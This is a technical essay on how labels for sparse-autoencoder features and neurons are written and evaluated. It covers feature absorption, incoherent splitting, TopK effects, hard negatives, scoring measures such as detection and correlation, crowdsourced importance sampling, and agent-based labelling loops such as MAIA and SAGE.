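Feature 6510 in one SAE for Gemma 2 2B looks like a detector of tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the match rate and the sensitivity and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. On a prompt of S words, it was active on every word except "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word, was active there instead.

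The training penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "short" as the vector s + t, where s stands for "starts with S", t stands for everything else about the word, and the two are perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE can rebuild this vector perfectly in two ways:

| Solution | Activation of "starts with S" | Activation of "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
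| Absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With absorption, the direction of the "short" feature is (s + t)/√2, so an activation of √2, or 1.41, gives s + t without any help. Training penalises the total activation, so it favors this solution. The encoder can achieve it by computing the "starts with S" activation as

f(x) = max(0, s · x − t · x)

The feature's activation is 1 for other S words but 0 for "short" because training has given it a negative weight for that word.

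The merged direction works because "short" always starts with S. It would be wrong for independent topics such as tennis and mortgages, since either can occur alone. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation with four invented features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all. The researchers then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The SAE's unit for the more common feature stopped responding when both were present. A unit like that has a match rate of 100% but a sensitivity of 80%.

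In the real model, feature 1085 carried the missing information. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as feature 6510's, but its activation on "short" was about five times as large as 6510's usual activation. Switching off 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of 1085's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

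Neither feature's active inputs would reveal this. Feature 6510 activates on words starting with S, and a reader looking at those words has no reason to notice that one is missing. Feature 1085 activates on forms of "short", so the label "short" looks complete even though the feature also encodes that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

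A hard negative is an input that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. It shows that the label is too broad, but correcting the label is awkward. "Starts with S, except *short*" accurately covers one exception, but a feature with 50 exceptions would need a list. It may then be more useful to keep the simple label and report its sensitivity, the fraction of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature.

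### Incoherent splitting

An SAE can also divide a concept between two features, often harmlessly. In another of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied, one feature responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L", and a person could describe each accurately. Kim and colleagues call it "incoherent splitting" when two features divide a concept without a clear conceptual boundary.

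One example comes from an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13143 is active on "station", "static" and "Stanford", so a reader would naturally label it "words starting with *sta*". Feature 13256 is active on "state". An expert noticed that 13143 seemed to cover every word starting with *sta* except "state". The labels matched what each feature responded to, and the expert found the fault only by reading the two sets of examples side by side.

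A reader who saw only 13143 could become suspicious because "state" was missing from a large, fair sample, but only if they thought of the word. The absence of owls raised a similar suspicion in the plaxium experiment.

Three experts each used Kim and colleagues' software to classify all 16,384 features, labelling some by hand and leaving the rest to a trained classifier. They ended up with 57, 18 and 42 incoherently split features, 0.1% to 0.4% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the experts' classifications caught only 23% to 44% of the incoherent splits in a reference set that one of the researchers prepared with a language model's help.

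The software also focuses on pairs of features whose directions are similar, with a default threshold of 0.40 on a scale where 1 means identical. Feature 1085's direction has a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, so this kind of screening would probably have missed the absorption of "short". Testing every word that fits the label would find both faults, whatever the features' directions.

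### When other features decide whether a unit is silent

In a TopK SAE, a common design, a feature can be silent because other features scored higher. The encoder scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If k is 128, a feature with the same score on two inputs can be active on one, where it ranks 100th, and silent on the other, where it ranks 129th.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* tests how much this matters by rewording texts and checking whether the features that were active stay active. The researchers trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k, in every combination. Averaged over the widths, the results for rare features were:

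| Features kept (k) | Share of rare features' activity that survived rewording | Inputs with a close contest at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Width made almost no difference, with averages between 57.0% and 58.9%. The SAEs with a larger k also reconstructed the model's activations more accurately, so someone judging by reconstruction alone would prefer the ones with less reliable rare features. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. In one case, a feature ranked 128th on the original sentence fell to 155th on a rewording that kept the content, so it went silent.

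This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity tends to rise when more features are active. The type of SAE can't be the whole explanation, because their comparison included TopK SAEs. The tests differ more, since Tian and colleagues modelled their new texts mostly on top examples, where a feature is likely to be well above the cut-off. The rewording test counts every active feature, including those barely above it, and a larger k admits more of these weakly active features. A rewording can also remove the word a feature detects. A feature for the word "once" should stop firing when "once" becomes "on one occasion", and counting this as a failure makes the feature look less reliable than it is.

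The researchers reduced the problem by adding a training penalty for active features that don't stay above their closest competitors after rewording. On texts they hadn't used to design the penalty, survival among rare features in GPT-2 rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The penalty gave no improvement on Gemma 2 9B, where fewer inputs had closely matched features at the cut-off.

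These results give label writers a reason to record a silent feature's score when testing a TopK SAE. An input about a dormant volcano is good evidence for the label "erupting volcanoes" if the feature ranks 5,000th on it, but not if the feature ranks 130th, just behind two competitors.

### Using units as detectors

Missed inputs matter most when someone uses a unit to detect something. Researchers at Anthropic hoped, for example, that SAE features could detect whether a prompt has led a model to think about dangerous biological information. If absorption stopped a feature from activating on one kind of dangerous request, the feature would miss every request of that kind, and examining its activating inputs would not reveal the problem.

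Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in several open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and a readout of what they contribute to the model's output. The neurons needed no further training and no labelled examples. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches or searches for similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

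This is practical evidence in favor of top examples. If labels based on them were usually badly wrong, an agent relying on them would have struggled to pick useful neurons. But the selection also used the neurons' effects on output, so the result can't be attributed to the top passages alone. Beating a keyword search also doesn't require high sensitivity, since a keyword search misses any harmful request that avoids the keywords.

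The trained classifiers' advantage is consistent with the effect of hard negatives. Their training data included both harmful and harmless texts, so training could correct them when they missed a harmful text or flagged a harmless one. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues similarly found that simple classifiers trained on the model's activations outperformed the first-letter features of every SAE they tested. SAEs with few active features tended to have first-letter features with a high match rate and low sensitivity, while those with many active features tended towards the reverse.

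Combining units can recover some of the inputs that a single unit misses. A detector for words starting with L improved markedly when it used both the lowercase and the capital feature. Adding feature 13256 to 13143 would likewise cover "state", which 13143 misses. But someone must first find the feature that covers the missed inputs, by looking at what else is active when the first feature is inactive.

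### Showing hard negatives to the explainer

The most direct way to fix broad labels is to show the explainer inputs that fit the label but leave the unit silent. A contrastive explainer reads active inputs alongside similar silent ones and describes the difference. If a unit activates on "The volcano erupted again before dawn" but not on "The volcano has been extinct for two million years", the contrast supports the label "erupting volcanoes" rather than "volcanoes". The explainer can also refine a label over repeated rounds. It proposes a label, another model writes texts that fit it, and the explainer revises the label after seeing which texts left the unit silent.

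*SAEExplainer* (2026), which uses activations to train an explainer, reports two large corrections to existing labels. Neuronpedia's label for one feature described instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. The trained explainer named the programming language Dart and particular objects used in it, and texts written from this label activated the feature strongly. For another feature, an existing method had proposed third-person singular verbs, but the actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

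"Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so every active input fitted the wrong label as well as the right one. Any ordinary sentence with "walks" or "sings" would have ruled out the wrong label. But the researchers picked these two cases to illustrate their method's strengths, so we can't tell from them how often labels need such a correction. Both cases also compare complete methods, so the difference could come from the explainer's training as a whole.

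The gain Liu and colleagues measured over many neurons came from feedback on how well labels predicted activations in general. Neither study isolates the effect of hard negatives. To do that, a study would have to give the same explainer the same active inputs twice, once with random silent inputs and once with an equal number of hard negatives, and then test both labels on new texts. According to the arithmetic, hard negatives should work clearly better than random silent inputs when a label is too broad, but little or no better when it is too narrow or leaves out a minority response, because the missing evidence is then among the active inputs.

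Hard negatives could also make some labels worse. An explainer shown that feature 6510 is silent on "short" might produce a spurious rule, such as "words starting with S that don't describe size", which would wrongly exclude "small". A text might also leave a unit silent because the relevant word came too early, as happened in some of Tian and colleagues' tests. Changing one thing at a time reduces this risk. If "The volcano is erupting" activates a unit and "The volcano is dormant" doesn't, neither length nor position can explain the difference, because the two texts are equally long and mention the volcano in the same place.

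## How labels are scored and which errors each score misses

Even a label written using hard negatives needs testing. Researchers have too many labels to check by hand, so they mostly rely on automatic scores. A score depends on the test inputs as well as the label. A label that is much too broad can score almost as well as a correct one if the test includes few inputs that fit the broad label but don't activate the unit.

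### Simulating a unit's activations

When OpenAI labelled the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, it scored each label by simulation. GPT-4 used the label to predict an activation for every token of some test texts, and the score was the correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

correlation = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the true activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Rescaling the predictions doesn't change the correlation, so predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 can score as well as predictions on the neuron's own scale.

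Half of the test texts activated the neuron strongly, and the other half were random. This mixture, called top-and-random sampling, helps because a small random sample might not activate a rarely active neuron at all, and a correlation is undefined if every activation is zero.

For the invented volcano unit, suppose for simplicity that the scorer makes one prediction per text, 8 if the text fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. One test uses the four eruption sentences and four unrelated texts like the committee minutes. The other uses all ten texts from the original table, including the two about extinct and dormant volcanoes.

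| Label | Correlation, top and unrelated texts | Correlation, all ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 0.995 | 0.49 |
| Erupting volcanoes | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The first test can't separate the two labels because both lead to the same eight predictions.

The vast majority of labels scored poorly, but OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, whose labels scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that, according to GPT-4, these labels accounted for most of the neurons' top-activating behaviour, which is a narrower claim than saying they describe the neurons' behaviour as a whole. The project's published credits list Leo Gao as the first to notice that the labels were overly broad. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

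### Asking which inputs activate the unit

Simulation is slow because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Detection scoring is easier because the scorer only has to decide, given the label, which texts activate the unit. EleutherAI, the research group that developed this method, points out that it needs less text in the prompt and works with smaller, faster models. The group takes active examples from every tenth of a feature's activation range, adds 20 random texts that don't activate the feature, and shows the scorer five texts at a time.

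Sampling the whole range improves on using only top examples, because a label that leaves out the lava cake recipe now loses points if the sample contains recipes, though the loss is small. If a minority response makes up 5% of the active texts, and half of all test texts are active, missing it lowers the score by 2.5 percentage points. With 100 test texts and a score near 90%, the score's standard error is 3 points, which is larger than that loss.

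The silent half of the test has a bigger weakness. If the scorer applies the label correctly and the two halves are equal in size, then

detection score = ½ × match rate + ½ × (1 − share of silent inputs that fit the label)

In the earlier collection of a million passages, the match rate was 95%, and the broad label fit 1.9% of the silent passages. Its detection score would be 96.5%, although the sensitivity was under 5%. A much better label that fit the same 950 active passages but only 50 silent ones would score 97.5%. Among 50 random silent passages, the broad label would cause about one mistake.

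A variant called fuzzing marks certain tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the unit. This can expose a label that names the subject of a text when the unit responds to its punctuation. But it doesn't show whether other texts on the same subject fail to activate the unit.

Each choice of test inputs favors a different kind of label:

| Test inputs | Labels that tend to score well | Errors that tend to go unnoticed |
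|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | Any label broad enough to fit them all | Too broad, or missing weaker responses |
| Top and random inputs | Labels that fit the top examples and little random text | Moderately too broad, or missing weaker responses |
| Active inputs of all strengths and random silent ones | Labels that also cover common weaker responses | Too broad, if the topic is rare |
| Active inputs and hard negatives | Labels that separate similar inputs | How often the label fails on ordinary text |
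| Inputs written to fit the label, and random ones | Narrow labels | Too narrow |

Oikarinen and colleagues explain the weakness in the last row. A test that treats only the newly written inputs as fitting the label counts all other inputs as not fitting, even those that do fit. Researchers therefore choose measures that this error doesn't affect, but those measures also fail to detect when a label is too narrow. One such measure, used to test PRISM's labels, compares written texts with random ones.

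### Two tests for the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated 18 measures by checking whether each one gives a worse score to a worse label. Their imaginary neuron from earlier, active on two dogs and a cat out of six animals, shows why this isn't automatic:

| Label | Match rate | Sensitivity | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
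| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Only intersection over union, the overlap measure from Network Dissection, puts "pet" alone at the top.

The missing-labels test applies this idea to any neuron whose correct concept is known. It randomly removes half the inputs from the list of those that contain the concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly adds inputs until the list is twice its original length, which imitates a label that is too broad. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests.

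The researchers ran the tests in eight settings, with image and language models, and also on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure had to pass everywhere. The table gives results for real networks and for 11 of the measures:

| Measure | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
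| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |

Detection scoring estimates balanced accuracy when half of the test inputs are active. AUC is the chance that a random active input fits the label better than a random silent one, counting ties as half. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages. AUPRC combines the match rate and the sensitivity across every cut-off for what counts as fitting. Of the 18 measures, only the five marked "Yes" passed.

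The two rows for correlation use the same formula on different samples. With all inputs, the score fell for 99.9% of neurons after the researchers doubled the list. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, it fell for only 60.3%. The problem with OpenAI's score was therefore mainly its sample. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored SAE features using rank correlation on a similar sample, and that score failed both tests.

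The extra-labels test adds pictures at random, but a real label that is too broad adds related ones, such as the bears and monkeys that "animal" adds to "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got essentially identical results. They also stress that passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can change the similarity a lot.

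### Why rare activation hides broad labels

Almost every measure passes the extra-labels test when a neuron is active on at least 10% of inputs, and most failures appear as activation becomes rarer.

Suppose a unit is active on a share γ of all inputs and its label fits exactly those inputs. Doubling the number of fitting inputs adds errors on a share γ/(1 − γ) of the silent ones. The changes are

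fall in balanced accuracy = γ / (2 × (1 − γ))

fall in F1 = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

F1 is twice the number of inputs that are active and fit the label, divided by the number that are active plus the number that fit. It doesn't count silent inputs that don't fit the label, so having many of them doesn't make the errors matter less. Balanced accuracy, by contrast, barely drops when a label also fits some silent inputs, because these errors are a tiny share of a huge silent group.

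| Share of inputs that activate the unit | Fall in balanced accuracy | Fall in F1 | How often top-and-random correlation fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.33 | 92.8% |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.33 | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.33 | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 0.33 | 0.1% |

The last column comes from simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, and the chance of sampling a wrongly added label explains its values. The correlation can fall only if at least one of the 25 random inputs has such a label. When γ is 1%, about 1% of silent inputs have an added label, so the chance that 25 draws include at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

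Sparse autoencoder features usually activate much less often than that. For the Neuronpedia feature active on 0.033% of tokens, the chance would be under 1%. Reading more random text would solve this but take a lot of work, because a unit active on 0.1% of inputs would need about 3,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one such error.

In the million-passage example, the measures that pass the tests give very different results for the two labels. F1 is 0.95 for the label that fits 1,000 passages and 0.09 for the one that fits 20,000, and the correlation over all passages drops from 0.95 to 0.21. The detection score drops by only one point.

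### An early audit of high-scoring labels

Soon after OpenAI released the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked those for the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own score. To find labels that were too broad, it used newly written texts that fitted each label. To find labels that were too narrow, it used existing text and had a model judge which passages fitted.

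They reported a precision (their term for sensitivity) of 0.64, so about 36% of the inputs that fitted a label did not activate the neuron. These labels were still informative, because 64% is far above chance for a neuron that is active on a few percent of text, but they were the best-scoring labels out of about 300,000.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to top-and-random sampling, which brings the correlation closer to a match rate. Choosing the labels with the highest scores probably doesn't help either, because a label loses so little score for being broad. GPT-4 and GPT-2 are old models, so the audit's findings about their labels are now mainly of historical interest, but it is still relevant to any list of labels that researchers selected with a similar score.

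### Recognising a unit's extreme images

Human judges have the same problem when they see only a unit's top images and say whether the label fits, as in most studies. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used a task without labels. Raters saw the images that activated a unit most and least, then predicted which of two new images would activate it strongly. This tests whether people can pick up a pattern and apply it to new images, and it doesn't penalise units whose pattern is hard to put into words. But Oikarinen and colleagues class the result as a form of AUC, one of the measures that failed the extra-labels test. For example, if a unit responds to dogs, a rater who thinks the pattern is "animals" will still correctly choose an image of a dog over an image of a car.

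High success on extreme images also needn't carry over to moderate ones. The Arabic-script feature described earlier allows a rough calculation. Suppose a judge knows the label, sees one example that activates the feature and one random example, and has to say which is which. The judge picks the one with Arabic script, and guesses if both or neither have it. The success rate is

P(correct) = P(only the active one fits) + ½ × P(both fit or neither fits)

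Among the feature's strongest activations, 98% are Arabic script, compared with 0.13% of random tokens, so the judge would be right 99% of the time. Among its weakest activations, only 25% are Arabic, and the judge would be right 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same label and judge could therefore score as near-perfect or close to guessing, depending on whether a study tested only the strongest activations or only the weakest.

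### Sampling all inputs by importance

A better human study would ask raters about inputs from the whole dataset and compute a correlation, but this is expensive. At 0.4 cents per judgment, three ratings for each of 50,000 images cost 600 dollars for one label. A smaller random sample doesn't work well because it may contain no images that fit the label.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, solve this with importance sampling, which deliberately draws more informative images and then corrects for having done so. The program first computes the unit's activation on every image, which is cheap. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates how well each image fits the label. The program then chooses each image with probability

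q(x) = 0.8 × g(x) + 0.2 / N

where N is the number of images and g(x) is proportional to the product of two distances: how far the image's activation is from the average, and how far SigLIP's estimate is from its average. Raters judge the chosen images, and each judgment gets a weight of (1/N) / q(x). An image that was 50 times as likely to enter the sample as under random drawing therefore counts one fiftieth as much.

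This method finds hard negatives as well as active images. If a label fits 2% of images and SigLIP recognises them perfectly, g is 49 times as high for a silent image that fits the label as for an equally silent one that doesn't. The 0.2 in the formula limits the effect of SigLIP's errors by keeping every weight at 5 or below, so one unexpected image can't dominate the result.

Raters also make mistakes. In a trial on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, they were wrong about 23% of the time. For a concept in 500 of 50,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 385 images and wrongly mark about 11,400 others. The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to combine several ratings with a starting estimate of how likely the concept is. With a starting estimate of 5%, three "yes" votes raise the probability to 66%, but two "yes" votes and one "no" raise it only to 15%.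 A majority vote would treat both results as a definite "yes".

According to the paper's abstract, importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian method reduced the ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost of the full study from about $90,000 to $2,160. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported a larger reduction, from $108,000 to $720. That version measured an error rate of 13% on five neurons and used 90 images per neuron and two raters. The final version measured an error rate of 23% on ten neurons and used 180 images per neuron and three raters.

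How much importance sampling helps depends on how well the model SigLIP can detect a neuron's concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* groups neurons by this ability and compares the errors from 180 images. For the easiest group, about half of the neurons, importance sampling reduced the typical error in the correlation from 68% to 9%. For the hardest group, where SigLIP was close to guessing, the error stayed at 27%. Human judgment would probably be most useful for these concepts that are hard to recognise automatically.

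The study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models. Averaged over both models, the labels correlated with the activations as follows:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 |
| MAIA | 0.11 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 |

Linear Explanations, a method by Oikarinen and Weng, fits a neuron's whole activation range and is limited here to one concept per neuron. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect both use language models and focus on the images that activate a neuron most. The researchers think this focus made the two methods' labels too specific, and that the labels also varied more in quality from neuron to neuron.

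The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the table suggests. The version tested learns from SigLIP's outputs, and the scores above also use SigLIP for their starting estimates. When the researchers used the same starting estimate for every image, the lead over CLIP-Dissect in one model shrank from 0.09 to 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. Linear Explanations still came first in both models with every method the researchers used to combine the ratings.

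Even the best correlation is low, partly because raters make errors and each label is limited to one concept. But the label with a 95% match rate and 5% sensitivity would also get a correlation of 0.21, so a label could fit nearly every active image and still score this poorly. The 2025 version adds that methods relying on top examples might do better on SAE features, which are more likely to have a single meaning.

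### Scores for partly random features

A label can also be accurate without showing that its unit is an important part of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested what high scores mean by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. If interpretability scores measure what an SAE has learned, these restricted versions should score much lower than fully trained ones.

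One study scored 200 features from each SAE by detection. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 top examples. A separate copy then used the label to judge which texts activated the feature, given 50 that did so at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not. Ordinary SAEs averaged 0.90, and SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points averaged 0.87. The restricted SAEs also came close to the ordinary ones on two other common tests, one for features that identify a topic and one for features that can change a fact in the model's answer.

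The "close to random" rule still leaves room for learning. It required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A direction can meet this rule by combining 0.8 times the starting vector with 0.6 times any perpendicular vector that training finds useful. It can therefore have a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

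The restriction also applied to the decoder, but the encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature, remained free to learn. Because a label describes what activates the feature, a high score for these labels is less surprising than the word "random" suggests.

Fixing the encoder's directions at random is a harder test for labels, because training can then change only each feature's threshold and the decoder. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7, so the score does separate them from ordinary features. But 30% is a lot for untrained directions, and some had sensible labels about abstract topics.

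Korznikov and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, as evidence that SAEs find features even in language models with no learned structure. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with completely random ones on an image model, looking at images from four levels of each feature's activation range. In two of the four layers studied, some trained features had clearer themes than random ones. In the other two, many trained features were as hard to interpret as random ones.

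A random network can produce these results because its input texts still have structure, and similar texts can produce similar vectors. A random direction may then be most active on a group of texts about deadlines, just as the random directions in BERT were most active on groups of similar sentences. "Deadlines" would be a correct label for that direction, even though training had no part in creating it.

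So a high score is evidence that a label helps predict when a unit is active, but not good evidence that the unit is one of the parts the trained model builds its computations from. The results don't show that trained SAE features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

The detection score may also have narrowed the gap, because it barely penalises broad labels for rare features. Two sets of labels could therefore have similar scores but very different sensitivities. Adding hard negatives to the same 200-feature comparison would show whether the advantage of trained features is still so small.

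### Using cheap scores to rank labels

One reason to use cheap scores is the number of labels. Paulo and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, would need tens of millions. At $2.16 per label, a crowdsourced check of ten million would cost $21.6 million. A biased score is also good enough for discarding the worst labels, as long as it puts the labels in the right order.

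Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on units whose function they knew, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, each of which represents one class. They scored many pairings of neurons and labels, and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored higher than the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets close to 0.

| Measure | Ranking performance |
|---|---|
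| Correlation, all inputs | 0.88 |
| F1 score or intersection over union | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| Match rate | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy did almost as well as F1, although it had failed the extra-labels test. This supports using detection scoring to reject labels that are about the wrong thing. The figure for balanced accuracy is probably optimistic for a real pipeline, because it comes from complete datasets and a pipeline might use 100 texts. The low figure for top-and-random correlation is also partly due to sample size, since it used only 50 inputs.

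Ranking a correct label above one that is slightly too broad is harder. The two labels in the million-passage example fit the same active passages but different numbers of silent ones, so even a perfect scorer can tell them apart only if the test includes a silent passage that fits the broad label. A test with 50 random silent passages has about a 62% chance of including one. If the broad label fitted 0.2% of passages instead of 2%, the chance would be under 10%, and the two labels would usually tie.

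Scores are also hard to compare across units. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that these scores make it hard to separate the quality of the explanation and its test from how interpretable the unit is. A label with a score of 0.6 may be a poor description of a simple unit or the best available description of a complicated one. Even a high score does not guarantee an accurate label. Tian and colleagues found features with scores of at least 0.9 that did not activate on most texts resembling the ones that activated them.

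Automatic scores do better when they cover the whole range of inputs. Before the crowdsourced study, its researchers ranked the same labelling methods using SigLIP's estimates on the full dataset. The ranking matched the one from human ratings for one of the two models, and differed only in the order of two neighbouring methods for the other. The human scores also used SigLIP's estimates, so the agreement isn't fully independent, but Linear Explanations also came first by a simple majority vote. By the supplement's estimate, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron.

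The ranking also agreed fairly well with a practical test, in which the researchers used the labels to find neurons that could recognise classes the model had never trained on, such as types of scene. On average, labels from Linear Explanations led to the best neurons and those from Describe-and-Dissect to the worst, although Linear Explanations had only a tiny lead over CLIP-Dissect on one of the three datasets.

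Automatic scoring can therefore take little compute without relying on top examples. For a text unit, a pipeline could keep its usual detection test and also check whether the unit activates on 50 texts that fit the label. Only two or three of the 50 would activate it for the broad label from the million-passage example, compared with about 47 for the narrower label.

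## Labels tested by experiment and by effects on output

Running a unit on 50 texts written to fit its label can show that the label is too broad, but someone still has to find a better one. Researchers now often give both jobs to an agent, a language model that can run experiments on a unit and revise the label when the results contradict it. Others describe a unit's effect on the model's output instead of the inputs that activate it.

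Each approach supplies different evidence:

| Approach | Silent inputs that fit the label | Weak activations | Minority responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading inputs selected by activation | Never seen | Seen if the sample covers the whole range | Seen if the sample is large and covers the whole range |
| Choosing or writing inputs to test a label | Found directly | Measured for the inputs someone tries | Found only if someone thinks of them |
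| Measuring effects on the output | Not found | Shows whether they matter | Can show that two responses do the same job |

An agent given the label "volcanoes" can write a sentence about a dormant volcano and find that the invented unit doesn't activate, but the label gives it no reason to test a recipe for lava cake. Removing the unit's weak activation on the boiler sentence would show whether it affects what the model writes, which can't be learned from reading the sentence.

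### MAIA and its costs

MAIA, an early labelling agent from 2024, studies image models. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses a set of interpretability tools to find out what a unit responds to and where a model fails, repeatedly making new images and selecting representative ones. For example, it could replace the dog in a picture with a cat and measure the change in activation.

Experiments did not guarantee good labels. In the crowdsourced comparison of five methods, MAIA's labels had a correlation of only 0.11 with the activations, about half that of the best method. The comparison used GPT-4o to run MAIA, and *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the first run produced no description for about 10 of 100 neurons in one model and 20 of 100 in the other. The researchers also tried open models, but these often failed to write working code or lost track of the images. MAIA's poor result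 may therefore have been due as much to the models available to run it as to the use of experiments.

Heavy resource use is a more lasting problem. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for the thousands of features in an SAE, but feasible once a selection step has reduced them to a handful. The same applies to later agents, so they suit a shortlist of important units better than a first pass over all of them.

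### One agent's loop

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses GPT-5 to label SAE features. The agent reads the ten texts that most activate a feature and proposes four labels. It is told to make specific claims that an experiment could test, including one about what might not activate the feature.

For each label, the agent writes a text that should activate the feature strongly if the label is right. A program runs the model on the text and returns the activations. The agent accepts the label if the activation is as strong as predicted, and rejects it if repeated tests fail. If the prediction was partly right, the agent revises the label and writes a new test. If the result contradicts the prediction, the agent can keep the label for another round and try a different text to find out why the first one failed. Testing ends when the agent has accepted or rejected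 every label or run out of turns. The agent then combines the accepted labels into one description, which can have several parts if the feature is polysemantic.

In one case, Neuronpedia's public label for a feature was English negative contractions using "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", and the feature had zero activation on both. The agent's final label named only the ending of "can't". Texts with "can't" fit both labels, so distinguishing them required testing other "n't" contractions, such as "won't".

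Another feature responds to code that stops two parts of a program from using the same data at once, often with a command called a lock. The agent confirmed this in several programming languages and then tested "He turned the lock on the door", which left the feature at its baseline. This showed that the feature doesn't simply detect the word "lock", but the test was less informative because the original label was already about programming and wouldn't have fitted a sentence about a door either.

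In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe an agent that tests every label on near misses. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It scores the label on seven measures and proposes revisions based on the weakest scores. One feature's original label was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels all added that the text was in informal French. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

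### How much the loops improve labels

Han and colleagues compared their agent's labels with Neuronpedia-style labels, using GPT-5 for both. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in three models. One measure was the share of sentences written from a label that activated the feature to at least half its highest level in the top ten examples. The other was the correlation between activations predicted from the label and the true ones, on new texts from high, medium and low activation levels. Averaged over the 12 layers, the results were:

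| Measure | Neuronpedia-style labels | Agent's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Written sentences that activated the feature strongly | 30% | 59% |
| Correlation with true activations | 0.64 | 0.71 |

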